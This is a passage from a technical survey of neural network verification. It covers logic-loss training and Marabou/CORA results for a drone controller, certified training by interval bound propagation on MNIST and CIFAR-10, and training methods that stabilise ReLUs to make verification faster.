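| Property | Plain | DL2 | Fuzzy logic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far above | 3.0; 96.88; 34.38 | 5.5; 100; 98.44 | 5.7; 100; 98.44 |
| Near the line | 3.0; 23.44; 0 | 8.6; 100; 95.31 | 9.0 to 9.4; 100; 82.81 to 85.94 |
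| Fast dive | 3.0; 0; 0 | 10.2; 100; 95.31 | 9.7; 100; 92.19 |
| Lipschitz | 3.0; 57.81; 0 | 15.4; 100; 71.88 | 18.0; 100; 93.75 |

The gains over plain training are large for every property. Differences between the logics are harder to interpret, partly because there is only one run per method. All the satisfaction rates are multiples of 1/64, so the test set probably had 64 points, and DL2's lead on the fast dive amounts to two of them.

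The experiment also hardly tests how the logics combine statements. Three of the properties require the output to satisfy a single inequality. The near-the-line property requires two, but the output cannot be below 0.184 and above 0.19 at once, so at least one of them always holds. When one side of a fuzzy "and" is fully true, the result is the value of the other side. Consistent with this, Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic reached the same 82.81%, with almost identical errors.

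Training for the Lipschitz property reduced accuracy the most. The error grew about fivefold with DL2, to 0.0018, and about sixfold with fuzzy logic, to 0.0022. A typical error is then roughly two thirds of the 0.003 that the near-the-line property allows between the output and the middle of its range.

A controller that always gives the same output satisfies the Lipschitz property perfectly, so its error would be a useful baseline. The lowest error it can achieve is the standard deviation of the recorded outputs, which the paper does not give. If the outputs were spread evenly over the range, that error would be 29% of the range. If they cluster around the middle, it could be close to the fuzzy-logic network's 18%, which would mean that the network had learned very little about steering.

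The units of the Lipschitz property are also unclear. Taken literally, the property allows outputs to differ by 0.3 when two inputs are one metre apart. That is 25 times the output range, so almost any sensible controller should pass at random points, yet the network from plain training failed at 42% of them. The program probably compared rescaled inputs and outputs, and anyone verifying the property would need to know the scaling.

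### What Marabou could prove

The framework paper has no verification results for the drone. Flinkow's January 2026 slides, *Differentiable Logic for Correct-by-Construction Neural Networks*, repeat the fast-dive figures but still give no verified rate.

Kessler and colleagues did run a verifier, on much smaller networks with 11 ReLUs. Each has at most $2^{11}=2{,}048$ combinations of on and off units. They used Marabou through the specification language Vehicle and stated the properties in terms of the drone's own position, as in $y\ge -x+y^*$. Marabou supports such relations between inputs, but not all verifiers do.

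Kessler and colleagues looked for the value of the distance $y^*$ at which a proof succeeded. For the far-above property and its mirror image, far below, a smaller value is better because the guarantee starts closer to the line. The DL2 and Gödel networks were trained with the framework paper's method at $y^*=2$.

| Property | Plain | Adversarial training | DL2 | Gödel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Far above: pitch down | from 46 m | from 30 m | from 30 m | from 27 m |
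| Far below: pitch up | from 42 m | from 42 m | from 42 m | from 42 m |
| Near the line | not proved | not proved | – | – |
| Fast dive | proved | proved | proved | proved |

Kessler and colleagues see a clear improvement on the far-above property, but they call the distances too large to be useful in practice. Some of the proofs are probably also trivial. If their height range matches the framework paper's, a drone can be at most $41.71+4.20=45.91$ m above the line and 41.20 m below it. No input then meets the condition at 46 m above or 42 m below, so the property holds for any network. In that case, Marabou proved nothing of substance about the far-below property for any network, or about the far-above property for the plainly trained one.

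The proofs from 30 m and 27 m cover real inputs, but only about 7% and 9% of the combinations of position and height. The 2 m version used in training covers about half.

This experiment includes the comparison with adversarial training that the image experiments lacked. Because the controller predicts a number and not a class, Kessler and colleagues adapted the method. In each pass through the data, they use an attack to search for the nearby input that changes the output most relative to its distance, and they add the largest such ratio to the prediction loss. This penalty contains no formula about the line, yet it did as well as DL2 on the far-above property. Gödel logic did 3 m better, but with only one network per method, that is weak evidence that the formula helped.

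The fast-dive result is puzzling. Kessler and colleagues report a proof for every network at every distance, including the plainly trained one, and conclude that the property is easy. In the framework paper, however, the plainly trained network violated nearly the same property at every random point. The different networks and regions may explain the reversal, but one this complete could also come from a mistake in scaling or in the direction of an inequality.

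The results for the far-above property are in similar tension. In the framework paper, the DL2 network passed the attack in 63 of 64 boxes, and those boxes should cover most of the region more than 2 m above the line. If the attack missed no violations, a verifier should be able to prove most of the 2 m property for that network. For Kessler and colleagues' DL2 network, the property was not proved at any distance below 30 m. That network is different and smaller, so the two results do not contradict each other. Running Marabou on the framework paper's network would show whether the attack missed violations.

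The mismatch between the trained and verified regions looks fixable. Flinkow and colleagues mention convex hulls as a more precise alternative to boxes but warn about the computation they require. For a single sloping edge, a simpler correction should be enough. Whenever the attack lands at a point where $x+y<2$, the program adds half the shortfall to each of $x$ and $y$, which moves the point to the nearest place on the edge. It then applies the ordinary limits, repeating both steps if necessary. Training and verification could then use the same region.

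### Robustness, flight paths and what blocked the rest

Marabou could not verify the Lipschitz property as written. Kessler and colleagues could not put the distance between two inputs into the formula, so they used standard robustness instead. Marabou also did not support calling a network twice in one property, which they worked around by putting two copies of the network into one file.

They checked this property around the training points for plain and adversarial training only. With rescaled inputs, a radius of 0.001 and a limit of 0.01 on how far the output could move, Marabou proved it for 17.0% of points after plain training and 23.9% after adversarial training. At a radius of 0.01, Marabou ran out of time before finishing 100 points for the plainly trained network at three of the four limits tried. For the adversarially trained network, it finished at all four, with success rates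 from 0 to 100%. This is weak evidence that adversarial training made queries easier to settle, as well as making the property true more often.

These rates may partly measure how well the network fits the training data. The printed Vehicle code appears to compare the output at the changed input with the output recorded in the training data, instead of with the network's own output at the original input. A network that fits the data badly would then fail even if its output were the same at both inputs.

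None of this shows that the drone stays near the line, because a network can give acceptable commands one at a time and still fly the drone badly. Flinkow's 2026 slides give the example of ACAS Xu, whose networks can pass verification in isolation and still be unsafe once they control the aircraft. Kessler and colleagues wanted to prove that from any starting state the drone would eventually come within $y^*$ of the line and remain there. Marabou cannot handle the differential equations of flight. CORA can, but it cannot verify behaviour over unlimited time.

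Kessler and colleagues settled for a 20-second flight in CORA, which computes a set guaranteed to contain every state the drone can reach. The starting height ranged from 1.43 to 4.29 m and everything else was fixed. With the adversarially trained network, the whole set ended within 2 m of the line. With the plainly trained network, part of the set ended farther away, but the drone might still have succeeded because the computed set is larger than the set of states it can actually reach. They caution that the adversarially trained network may simply have been the better controller, and suggest comparing networks with equal prediction performance.

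Kessler and colleagues published no flight results for DL2 or Gödel logic. Differences in network structure and unresolved problems with Marabou kept them from fully investigating the logic-trained networks. In CORA, the aerodynamic equations made the computed sets grow until the program crashed, so they simplified the equations and split the starting range into pieces. Some runs still took more than eight hours.

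For simpler machines, a guarantee without a time limit is possible. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (Daggitt, 2026) gives one for a car model that moves in discrete steps. A proof by induction covers the car's motion and requires the neural network to satisfy only one inequality, which a verifier can check separately. That inequality could also be the specification for a logic loss. Kessler and colleagues had no such inequality for the drone, so even proving all their properties would not have bounded its distance from the line.

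## Certified training by bound propagation

A logic loss scores a network at the inputs that an attack finds, whereas certified training minimises a bound that covers every input in the region, as ART did for the ACAS Xu networks. Most certified training for image classifiers builds on interval bound propagation (IBP), which Mirman et al. and Gowal et al. published in 2018.

### From an input interval to a loss

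IBP gives every unit in the network a lower and an upper limit, starting with the pixels. It stores each interval as a centre $c$ and a half-width $r$. A linear layer with weights $W$ and biases $b$ turns these into

$$c' = Wc+b,\qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ holds the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU then replaces each end of the interval with zero if it is negative.

Take a network with two inputs, two hidden ReLUs and two classes:

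$$h_1=\max(0,\,x_1+x_2),\quad h_2=\max(0,\,x_1-x_2-0.1),\quad s_{\text{true}}=h_1,\quad s_{\text{rival}}=3h_2$$

The image is $(0.6,\,0.4)$ and the perturbation radius is 0.1.

1. The inputs range over $[0.5,\,0.7]$ and $[0.3,\,0.5]$.
2. Before the ReLUs, the first hidden unit has centre 1.0 and half-width 0.2, which gives $[0.8,\,1.2]$. The other has centre 0.1 and half-width 0.2, which gives $[-0.1,\,0.3]$.
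3. The ReLUs leave the first interval alone and cut the other to $[0,\,0.3]$.
4. The true class therefore scores between 0.8 and 1.2, and the rival between 0 and 0.9.
5. The true class's lead is at least $0.8-0.9=-0.1$.

With two classes, the cross-entropy loss is $\log(1+e^{-\text{lead}})$. On the original image the lead is 0.7 and the loss is 0.403. IBP puts the bound of −0.1 into the same formula and gets 0.744. With more classes, the loss is

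$$\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}}=\log\Big(1+\sum_{i\neq c}e^{-m_i}\Big)$$

where $m_i$ is the lower bound on the true class's lead over class $i$.

The property holds, since the lead is still 0.1 at the actual worst input, $(0.7,\,0.3)$, where the loss is 0.644. IBP fails to prove it because it combines the lowest value of $h_1$, which occurs at $(0.5,\,0.3)$, with the highest value of $h_2$, which occurs at $(0.7,\,0.3)$, although no single input produces both.

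Training can fix this by changing the network. If the rival's weight drops from 3 to 2.5, the bound on the lead becomes $0.8-0.75=0.05$, and the intervals prove the property. But the same weight helps the network recognise the rival class, so images of that class now get a lower score for their own label. Small weights keep intervals narrow but make the network less able to tell classes apart.

The computation is cheap, roughly two passes through the network, whereas a 20-step attack from two starting points needs 40 passes forward and backward. The difficulty is stability. In an untrained deep network the intervals can grow enormous. Gowal and colleagues therefore raised the radius from zero over hundreds of passes through the data, and moved gradually from the ordinary loss to the bound:

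$$\kappa\,\mathcal L_{\text{clean}}+(1-\kappa)\,\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}},\qquad \kappa \text{ falling from 1 to 0}$$

In 2021, Shi and colleagues shortened this schedule with smaller starting weights, an extra penalty and batch normalisation, which rescales each unit's values during training.

### Linear bounds early, intervals late

CROWN-IBP, which Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, uses intervals for the hidden units and a tighter method for the output. In the example, the interval $[-0.1,\,0.3]$ shows that the second hidden unit is unstable. A straight line through the ReLU's values at the two ends lies above the ReLU everywhere between them:

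$$h_2\le 0.75\,(x_1-x_2-0.1)+0.075$$

Substituting this into the lead gives

$$h_1-3h_2\;\ge\;-1.25\,x_1+3.25\,x_2$$

The right side's minimum over the input box is 0.1, at $(0.7,\,0.3)$. This matches the true worst case because the formula is still written in terms of $x_1$ and $x_2$, so each input has the same value everywhere it appears. Linear bounds are rarely exact in deeper networks.

CROWN-IBP starts training with these linear bounds and shifts to plain intervals as the radius grows. Methods that train on tight bounds throughout usually end with worse networks. Mao and colleagues repeat the usual explanation that tighter bounds make the loss less smooth and more sensitive to small changes in the weights. Interval bounds are loose at first, but they are easy to minimise, and training can reshape the network until they are tight enough.

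The shift does not suit every radius, though. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026) found that on CIFAR-10 the linear bounds had to fade out almost entirely at 8/255, while keeping a larger share of them to the end raised certified accuracy at 2/255.

### Mixing attacks with bounds

The error in an interval bound grows exponentially with depth, so training with IBP alone has to constrain a deep network severely. Most recent methods relax that constraint by also using adversarial attacks during training.

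SABR (Müller and colleagues, 2023) runs an attack and then applies IBP only to a small box around the point it finds. MTL-IBP (De Palma and colleagues, 2024) computes the loss at the attacked point and the full IBP loss, then averages them:

$$\mathcal L_{\text{MTL-IBP}}=(1-\alpha)\,\mathcal L_{\text{attack}}+\alpha\,\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}}$$

TAPS (Mao and colleagues, 2023) bounds the early layers with intervals and runs an adversarial attack on the later ones. The intervals' overestimate of the worst-case loss partly offsets the attack's underestimate.

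On the example network, with the rival's weight still at 3, the losses are:

| Loss | Inputs it covers | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | the original image | 0.403 |
| Adversarial | the attacked point $(0.7,\,0.3)$ | 0.644 |
| MTL-IBP, $\alpha=0.1$ | attacked point and whole box, averaged | 0.654 |
| SABR, inner radius 0.02 | small box around $(0.68,\,0.32)$ | 0.664 |
| CROWN-IBP, linear bound | whole box | 0.644 |
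| IBP | whole box | 0.744 |

The true worst-case loss is 0.644. The SABR and MTL-IBP losses exceed it here, but they aren't guaranteed to. A low SABR or MTL-IBP loss therefore doesn't prove that the worst-case loss is low, and a verifier has to prove that after training.

These methods also leave the verifier more work. Kaulen and colleagues retrained published CIFAR-10 configurations for a radius of 2/255 and checked them with CROWN, a fast incomplete verifier. For the IBP network, CROWN certified 53.2% of images and an attack failed on 57.5%, leaving at most 4.3% undecided. For MTL-IBP, the figures were 50.1% and 68.8%, leaving nearly 19% undecided. MTL-IBP's advantage in certified accuracy appears only when a complete verifier checks those undecided images.

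The newest methods add a teacher network. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which first trains a teacher adversarially. It then trains a student of the same size to match, on the attacked image, the probabilities the teacher gives for the clean image, and adds the IBP loss. Cross-entropy keeps falling as the true class's logit lead grows, but the distillation loss is lowest at a finite lead. If the teacher gives two classes 90% and 10%, the best lead for the student is $\log 9\approx 2.2$. Melis and colleagues suggest that this makes the loss smoother. An earlier method, CC-DIST, copies the teacher's internal features instead of its output probabilities.

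### Certified accuracy on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Every certified training method has settings that trade ordinary accuracy for certified accuracy, so a paper that reports one setting per method can make almost any method look good. Kaulen and colleagues automatically searched 300 settings for each method on each benchmark and kept each method's Pareto front, the settings where no other setting raised one accuracy without lowering the other. They trained a standard seven-layer convolutional network, CNN7, and verified it with α,β-CROWN, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image on CIFAR-10 and 300 seconds on MNIST. Mao and colleagues had used the same architecture in CTBENCH with another complete verifier, MN-BaB, and a limit of 1,000 seconds per image.

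Each cell gives ordinary accuracy, then certified accuracy, in percent. Where Kaulen and colleagues list two settings for a method, the table shows the one with higher certified accuracy.

| Method | MNIST 0.3, Mao and colleagues | MNIST 0.3, Kaulen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 2/255, Mao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 2/255, Kaulen and colleagues | CIFAR-10 8/255, Mao and colleagues | CIFAR-10 8/255, Kaulen and colleagues |
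|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.54 / 93.80 | 98.52 / 94.00 | 67.49 / 55.99 | 69.18 / 55.99 | 48.51 / 35.28 | 50.98 / 35.35 |
| CROWN-IBP | 98.48 / 93.90 | 97.94 / 93.25 | 67.60 / 57.11 | 76.33 / 60.94 | 48.25 / 32.59 | 52.47 / 34.41 |
| SABR | 98.66 / 93.68 | 98.75 / 93.55 | 77.86 / 63.61 | 80.15 / 64.44 | 52.71 / 35.34 | 54.93 / 34.96 |
| MTL-IBP | 98.74 / 93.90 | 98.66 / 93.73 | 78.82 / 64.41 | 79.87 / 64.54 | 54.28 / 35.41 | 54.18 / 35.27 |

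With plain training, CNN7 reaches 99.50% ordinary accuracy on MNIST and 91.27% on CIFAR-10.

Mixing in an attack helps a great deal at 2/255, where MTL-IBP beats IBP by 10.7 points of ordinary accuracy and 8.6 points of certified accuracy in the newer benchmark. At the two larger radii, IBP, the oldest method, certifies as many images as its successors, which mainly gain some ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences of up to 0.5 points as noise because that was the largest standard deviation they saw over three training seeds. By that standard, IBP, SABR and MTL-IBP are practically tied on MNIST.

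Older papers made the progress look larger. Shi and colleagues reported in 2021 that IBP had 97.67% ordinary and 93.10% certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3, and 66.84% and 52.85% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255. Early CROWN-IBP results on CIFAR-10 were 71.52% ordinary and 53.97% certified accuracy at 2/255, and 46.29% and 33.38% at 8/255; the two benchmarks credit these results to different papers. On MNIST at 0.3, the best later method's certified accuracy was 0.52 points higher than IBP's in the literature and 0.15 points higher in CTBENCH. This lead disappeared when Kaulen and colleagues tuned IBP as thoroughly as the other methods.

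All these figures are somewhat too high because Kaulen and colleagues followed the field's habit of choosing settings on the test images. When they chose settings on separate images for CIFAR-10, the resulting front was worse for every method at 2/255 and almost always worse at 8/255.

The choice of method also makes little difference for most individual images. Mao and colleagues counted how many of six certifiably trained MNIST networks were proved robust on each of the 10,000 test images at radius 0.3. All six were proved robust on 9,180 images, and none on 452. If the networks had failed independently, all six would have failed on almost no images.

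AD-CERT has 98.85% ordinary and 93.98% certified accuracy on MNIST at 0.3, 79.21% and 65.08% on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, and 53.69% and 35.84% at 8/255. Melis and colleagues call this the state of the art for ReLU networks, but they mostly compare their results, verified with α,β-CROWN, with results that Mao and colleagues verified with MN-BaB. Against the retuned methods in the table, AD-CERT leads in certified accuracy by about half a percentage point on CIFAR-10 and has no lead on MNIST. On TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, retuned MTL-IBP has 30.67% certified accuracy at 1/255 and AD-CERT has 28.19%. SortNet, an architecture that limits how fast its outputs can change, has 40.39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, more than any of these ReLU networks.

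Melis and colleagues compared AD-CERT with CC-DIST using the same teacher, training program and verifier. At 2/255, AD-CERT certified 65.20% and CC-DIST 59.80%, although CC-DIST had higher ordinary accuracy (81.04% against 79.21%). The CC-DIST paper reports 64.60%. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might close part of the gap, and say the main remaining difference between their set-up and that paper's is the teacher.

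### Beside the logic losses

For classification robustness, MTL-IBP can connect a logic loss to certified training through its coefficient $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0$, it minimises the cross-entropy at the attacked point, which is a lower bound on the worst-case loss and is also the QLL logic loss with $p=1$. At $\alpha=1$, it minimises the IBP upper bound on the worst-case loss. Values of $\alpha$ in between give losses between these two.

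AD-CERT's teachers and students show how moving along this scale can affect verification and accuracy, since both use the CNN7 architecture and aim at the same property. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the adversarially trained teacher has 88.67% ordinary accuracy and withstands a strong attack on 72.41% of images, but α,β-CROWN could not prove robustness for any of the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. The student withstands the attack on 68.39% of images and is proven robust on 65.08%, which narrows the gap to about three points. Its ordinary accuracy is 9.5 points lower than the teacher's, and at 8/255 the difference is almost 20 points.

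Certified training needs only a small weight on the bound. Melis and colleagues varied this weight, AD-CERT's $\alpha$, between 0.0005 and 0.05 on TinyImageNet. As $\alpha$ fell, standard accuracy and accuracy under attack rose. Certified accuracy also rose at first, then dropped sharply.

This is only indirect evidence about logic losses. The teacher's training loss had no clean-image term, while logic-loss training keeps one. CNN7 is also harder to verify than the small networks in the logic experiments, and verifiers such as BICCOS can verify many images on small adversarially trained networks.

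The closest published figures for the two approaches come from different experiments. In the 2026 comparison of logics by Flinkow and colleagues, QLL had its best-known result for classification robustness on MNIST:

| | QLL at $p=5$ | IBP, newest benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Radius | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Network | small, two layers with ReLUs | CNN7 with batch normalisation |
| Verifier and limit | Marabou, 30 seconds per query | α,β-CROWN, 300 seconds per image |
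| Images checked | about 100 | 10,000 |
| Tuning | none for individual logics | 300 settings, chosen on test images |
| Ordinary accuracy | 96.1% (plain: 97.6%) | 98.5% (plain: 99.5%) |
| Proved | 46.0% | 94.0% |

Differences in the network, the verifier or the tuning could each explain IBP's lead, but the radius cannot, because QLL had the smaller one. The verifier alone can make a large difference. The MTL-IBP configuration that De Palma and colleagues published for CIFAR-10 at 2/255 has a certified accuracy of 51.35% with an incomplete verifier and 63.24% with a complete one.

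QLL's verified rate of 93.4% on MNIST is not directly comparable to IBP's 94.0%, because the two rates are for different properties. QLL's rate is for the threshold property, which allows another class to score higher, and the radius was only 0.1.

As is commonly expected, certified training reduces accuracy more than training with logic losses on CIFAR-10, where even the best certified networks lose around ten points at 2/255. On MNIST, IBP loses one point of accuracy and gives proofs for 94% of images, while QLL in the table loses 1.5 points and gives proofs for 46%.

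### Which specifications can use a bound?

Cordeiro and colleagues write that IBP and certified training give stronger guarantees than differentiable logics but are usually limited in the properties they can specify. The benchmarks are consistent with this, since all their certified figures are for classification robustness with a limit on the change to each pixel. Mao and colleagues leave other ways of measuring the change to future work.

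Logic losses cover far more specifications than certified training does. *Vehicle* (2024), which presents the specification language of that name, explains that any well-typed specification can become a loss, depending on the logic, though training with that loss does not guarantee the property. The 2025 framework by Flinkow and colleagues is somewhat narrower because its formulas have no quantifiers and its input conditions must set constant limits.

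ART is strong evidence that this limit comes from the benchmarks and not from bounds themselves. It trained networks on bounds for ACAS Xu properties that contain "or" and cover large regions of a controller's inputs, and all 36 of the initially unsafe networks were proved safe after training.

The arithmetic of IBP points the same way. Its intervals for the class scores do not depend on the formula that comes afterwards. Let $u_i$ be the upper bound on how far class $i$ can outscore the true class, so that $u_i=-m_i$ and $u_c=0$. Putting these bounds into the QLL formula for classification robustness gives

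$$\tfrac1p\log\sum_i e^{p\,u_i}$$

At $p=1$ this equals $\mathcal L_{\text{IBP}}$, so ordinary IBP training already minimizes the logic loss of one particular formula, evaluated on bounds. For the clothing/footwear property, the sum would run only over the classes in the opposite group, and the rest of the program could stay the same.

Bound propagation also works for other formulas if the value of each connective never falls when the violation of one part rises. Replacing each violation with its upper bound then gives an upper bound on the violation of the whole formula. DL2's sum and product, minimum, maximum and QLL's connectives all meet this condition. STL's conjunction does not, because its value can fall when one of the margins rises, so a value computed from bounds on the margins may not bound the true value.

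Computing the DL2 loss on valid bounds would also ensure that it reaches zero only when the bounds prove the formula. QLL would need an extra check for formulas with "or", because its value can be negative even when both parts of the "or" fail.

Several properties that gave Marabou trouble also have simple bounds. For standard robustness, the output on the original image is a constant, so the ends of each output interval show how far that output can move. The traffic-sign rule limits the total probability of a group $G$. That total rises with the scores inside the group and falls with those outside, so

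$$\sum_{g\in G}\text{probability}(g)\;\le\;\frac{\sum_{g\in G}e^{U_g}}{\sum_{g\in G}e^{U_g}+\sum_{g\notin G}e^{L_g}}$$

where $L$ and $U$ are the lower and upper bounds on the raw scores. Swapping the two gives the lower limit.

"Or" is harder, even when the bounds on each part are exact. Suppose one part has violation $x$, the other has violation $-x$, and $x$ ranges from −1 to 1. At least one part holds at every input, but each part has a worst violation of 1, so combining the two bounds gives 1 and fails to prove that the "or" holds. Splitting the range at zero fixes this, because a single part then holds throughout each half. In ACAS Xu's property 2, different turns may outscore "clear of conflict" in different parts of the box, which is one reason why splitting helps there. Splitting is feasible with five inputs, but in 784 dimensions a program cannot split every pixel's range. In a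 small cube around one image, however, the same part of an "or" may well hold throughout.

Large input regions cause a separate problem because wide intervals produce loose bounds. The drone's "far above" property needs only a lower bound on one output, but the property's input box covers a 41-metre range of drone positions. IBP would also be affected by the mismatch between that box and the sloping line. A linear bound keeps the input variables in its formula, so a training program could minimise the bound directly over the region $y\ge 2-x$.

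For ACAS Xu and the drone, a zero loss on bounds would prove that the network meets the specification, because the training regions are the same as those in the specification. For images, it would prove this only for the cubes around training images, and the test images would still need a verifier.

### What a fair comparison would hold fixed

The 2026 comparison of logics didn't train any networks on bounds, while the two certified-training benchmarks didn't use a differentiable logic for training. A fair test would use the same architecture, dataset, formula, training radii and verified radii for every method. It would also give each method the same number of tuning trials on images outside the test set, and run each with several seeds.

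The clothing/footwear property would suit this test because it goes beyond classification robustness and contains no "or". One could evaluate the same QLL formula on the original image, at the attacked point, on the IBP bounds and on a weighted average of the last two. Any difference in verified rates would then come from where the formula is evaluated. Repeating the runs with DL2 would show how much the choice of logic matters. The comparison should also include cross-entropy at the attacked point, a control that the logic experiments left out.

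The comparison also needs a curve for each method instead of one number, because $\lambda$ and $\alpha$ both trade accuracy for proofs. With one number, a method could look better only because its setting gave up more accuracy. The verifier α,β-CROWN relies on linear bounds and might favour networks trained on bounds, so it would be useful to check the results with Marabou too.

Verification would need much less computing than it once seemed to. When Kaulen and colleagues cut the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image, they got the same fronts, and the total time for MTL-IBP at 2/255 fell from 1,311 hours to 208. The networks in the logic experiments are far smaller. Flinkow and colleagues list as future work adding ideas from certified training to their 2025 framework.

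## Training networks that are easier to verify

A verifier can fail to prove a property because the property is false, or because it runs out of time on a property that is true. In *Training for Faster Adversarial Robustness Verification via Inducing ReLU Stability*, Xiao, Tjeng and colleagues (2018) gave a complete verifier up to an hour per image to check an adversarially trained MNIST network on 100 images at a radius of 0.1. It proved classification robustness for 19 images, refuted it for 4 and timed out on the other 77. A strong attack had failed on 95% of test images, so the network was probably robust on most of the 77. Training can make such proofs easier without changing the specification.

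### The cost of an unstable ReLU

Each unstable ReLU doubles a complete verifier's worst case, so stabilising one halves it, as *Clip-and-Verify* notes. Ten unstable ReLUs allow 1,024 combinations of states, and thirty allow about a billion. In practice, verifiers rarely come near the worst case because they stop exploring a branch as soon as its bounds rule out a violation. One of Xiao and colleagues' networks averaged 101 unstable ReLUs per image, enough for $2.5\times10^{30}$ combinations, but the verifier solved each query in half a second on average.

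A benchmark in the 2026 verification competition isolates the effect of instability. Ladner and colleagues describe a program called Relusplitter, which rewrites a network so that it computes the same function with more unstable ReLUs. For example, if a ReLU's input $z$ always lies between 0.8 and 1.2, the ReLU is always on and outputs $z$. The expression $1+\max(0,z-1)-\max(0,1-z)$ also equals $z$, but it contains two unstable ReLUs. The rewritten network satisfies the same properties as the original but is harder to verify.

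### A penalty for instability

*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, the 2017 paper that introduced the verifier Xiao and colleagues used, suggested a training penalty that would increase the number of stable ReLUs. Xiao and colleagues built one. For each ReLU, the training program computes a lower bound $l$ and an upper bound $u$ on the input over the whole region, using interval arithmetic as IBP does. It then adds this term to the loss, multiplied by a small weight:

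$$-\tanh(1+u\cdot l)$$

If both bounds have the same sign, the ReLU is stable and the product $u\cdot l$ is positive, so the penalty is close to its minimum of −1. If the signs differ, the product is negative and the penalty can rise towards +1. The intervals in the previous section's two-ReLU network, $[0.8,\,1.2]$ and $[-0.1,\,0.3]$, give penalties of −0.96 and −0.75. For a very unstable ReLU with the interval $[-3,\,3]$, the penalty is almost flat, so its gradient mostly affects ReLUs that are already close to stable.

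Interval bounds are too wide, so the program also penalises some stable ReLUs, but it never misses an unstable one. In the third layer of one MNIST network, an average of 32 ReLUs were unstable. Plain interval arithmetic flagged 70, and Xiao and colleagues' tighter version flagged 43.

Stable units make a property easier to check but do not guarantee that it holds. In the two-ReLU network, the unstable unit computes $\max(0,\,x_1-x_2-0.1)$, and the rival class's score is three times that output. Raising the bias by 0.1 keeps the unit on throughout the region, which makes the network linear there and easy to verify. But the property is now false, because at $(0.7,\,0.3)$ the rival scores 1.2 and the true class 1.0. Before the change, the true class led by 0.1 at that point. Lowering the bias by 0.3 instead turns the unit off throughout the region, which makes the property easy to prove but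 makes the network worse at recognising the rival class. A stability penalty therefore needs a second loss that keeps the property true and the predictions accurate, and Xiao and colleagues used adversarial training for this.

### What each part contributed

Xiao and colleagues also used three simpler techniques:

- An $\ell_1$ penalty adds the absolute values of all weights to the loss, multiplied by 0.00002 on MNIST, which drives many weights towards zero.
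- Weight pruning sets every weight smaller than 0.001 in absolute value to zero.
- ReLU pruning replaces a ReLU with zero if fewer than 10% of training images turn it on, and with a plain linear unit if fewer than 10% turn it off.

Networks with fewer nonzero weights are easier to verify because the verifier's linear programs have fewer variables. The table shows the effect of adding each technique in turn on MNIST at a radius of 0.1. Times are averages per image, and "setup" is the time the verifier takes to compute bounds and build the problem before solving it.

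| Training | Test accuracy | Proved | Unknown | Unstable ReLUs | Setup | Solving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 99.17% | 19.00% | 77.00% | 1,518 | 651 s | 2,970 s |
| + $\ell_1$ penalty | 99.00% | 82.17% | 13.81% | 505 | 79 s | 22 s |
| + weight pruning | 98.99% | 89.13% | 5.80% | 503 | 19 s | 12 s |
| + ReLU pruning | 98.94% | 91.58% | 2.87% | 278 | 9.6 s | 6.4 s |
| + stability penalty | 98.68% | 94.33% | 0.05% | 101 | 5.0 s | 0.5 s |

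The first row covers the 100 images with a one-hour limit, and the others cover all 10,000 test images with a two-minute limit.

Most of the gain came from the $\ell_1$ penalty, a standard technique that takes one line of code. It raised the proved share by 63 percentage points, even though the verifier had a thirtieth of the time. Weight pruning nearly halved the solving time but hardly changed the number of unstable ReLUs, so solving time depends on more than stability. The stability penalty made solving 13 times faster, but the total time including setup fell only about threefold, from 16 to 5.5 seconds. The measured contribution of each technique depends on the order in which Xiao and colleagues added them.

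The next table compares networks with all three simpler techniques before and after adding the stability penalty.

| Setting | Test accuracy | Proved | Unknown | Solving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.2 | 98.40 → 98.10% | 86.45 → 89.79% | 4.26 → 0.19% | 9.4 → 1.1 s |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 97.75 → 97.33% | 77.99 → 80.68% | 5.84 → 1.02% | 11.8 → 2.8 s |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 64.64 → 61.12% | 45.53 → 45.93% | 4.70 → 1.86% | 21.8 → 13.5 s |
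| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.69 → 40.45% | 7.09 → 20.27% | 26.37 → 2.47% | 82.9 → 22.3 s |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the verifier proved the property for nearly three times as many images when the network was trained with the stability penalty, but it also refuted it for more, 77.3% compared with 66.5%. Without the penalty, the property could hold for between 7% and 31% of images, with the upper limit set by an attack. With the penalty, the range is 20% to 23%. The penalty may therefore have made the property hold for fewer images while making it much easier to prove. Accuracy also fell by ten points.

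Larger networks remained difficult to verify. On MNIST at radius 0.3, a larger network trained with the stability penalty had 251 unstable ReLUs, and the verifier verified only 59.6% of the 1,000 images it checked. IBP, which also stabilises ReLUs, now reaches about 94% at this radius on another architecture.

### Later methods on newer verifiers

*Training for Verification* (Xu, Mozumder and colleagues, 2024) compared the stability penalty with two new methods. Bias shaping shifts a unit's bias until the unit is stable, as in the example above. Stable pruning removes ReLUs that are on for only a narrow part of their input interval. Xu and colleagues combined each of the three methods with six ways of estimating which ReLUs are unstable, and tested the combinations on three networks with three verifiers and five random seeds.

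The best combinations did not reduce accuracy. The share of stable ReLUs rose by 55 percentage points on a six-layer MNIST network and by about one point on a convolutional CIFAR-10 network, where most ReLUs were already stable. Verifiers solved up to 5.9 times as many problems, counting both proofs and refutations, and in one case ran 14 times faster. Xu and colleagues chose radii at which proofs and refutations were about equally common.

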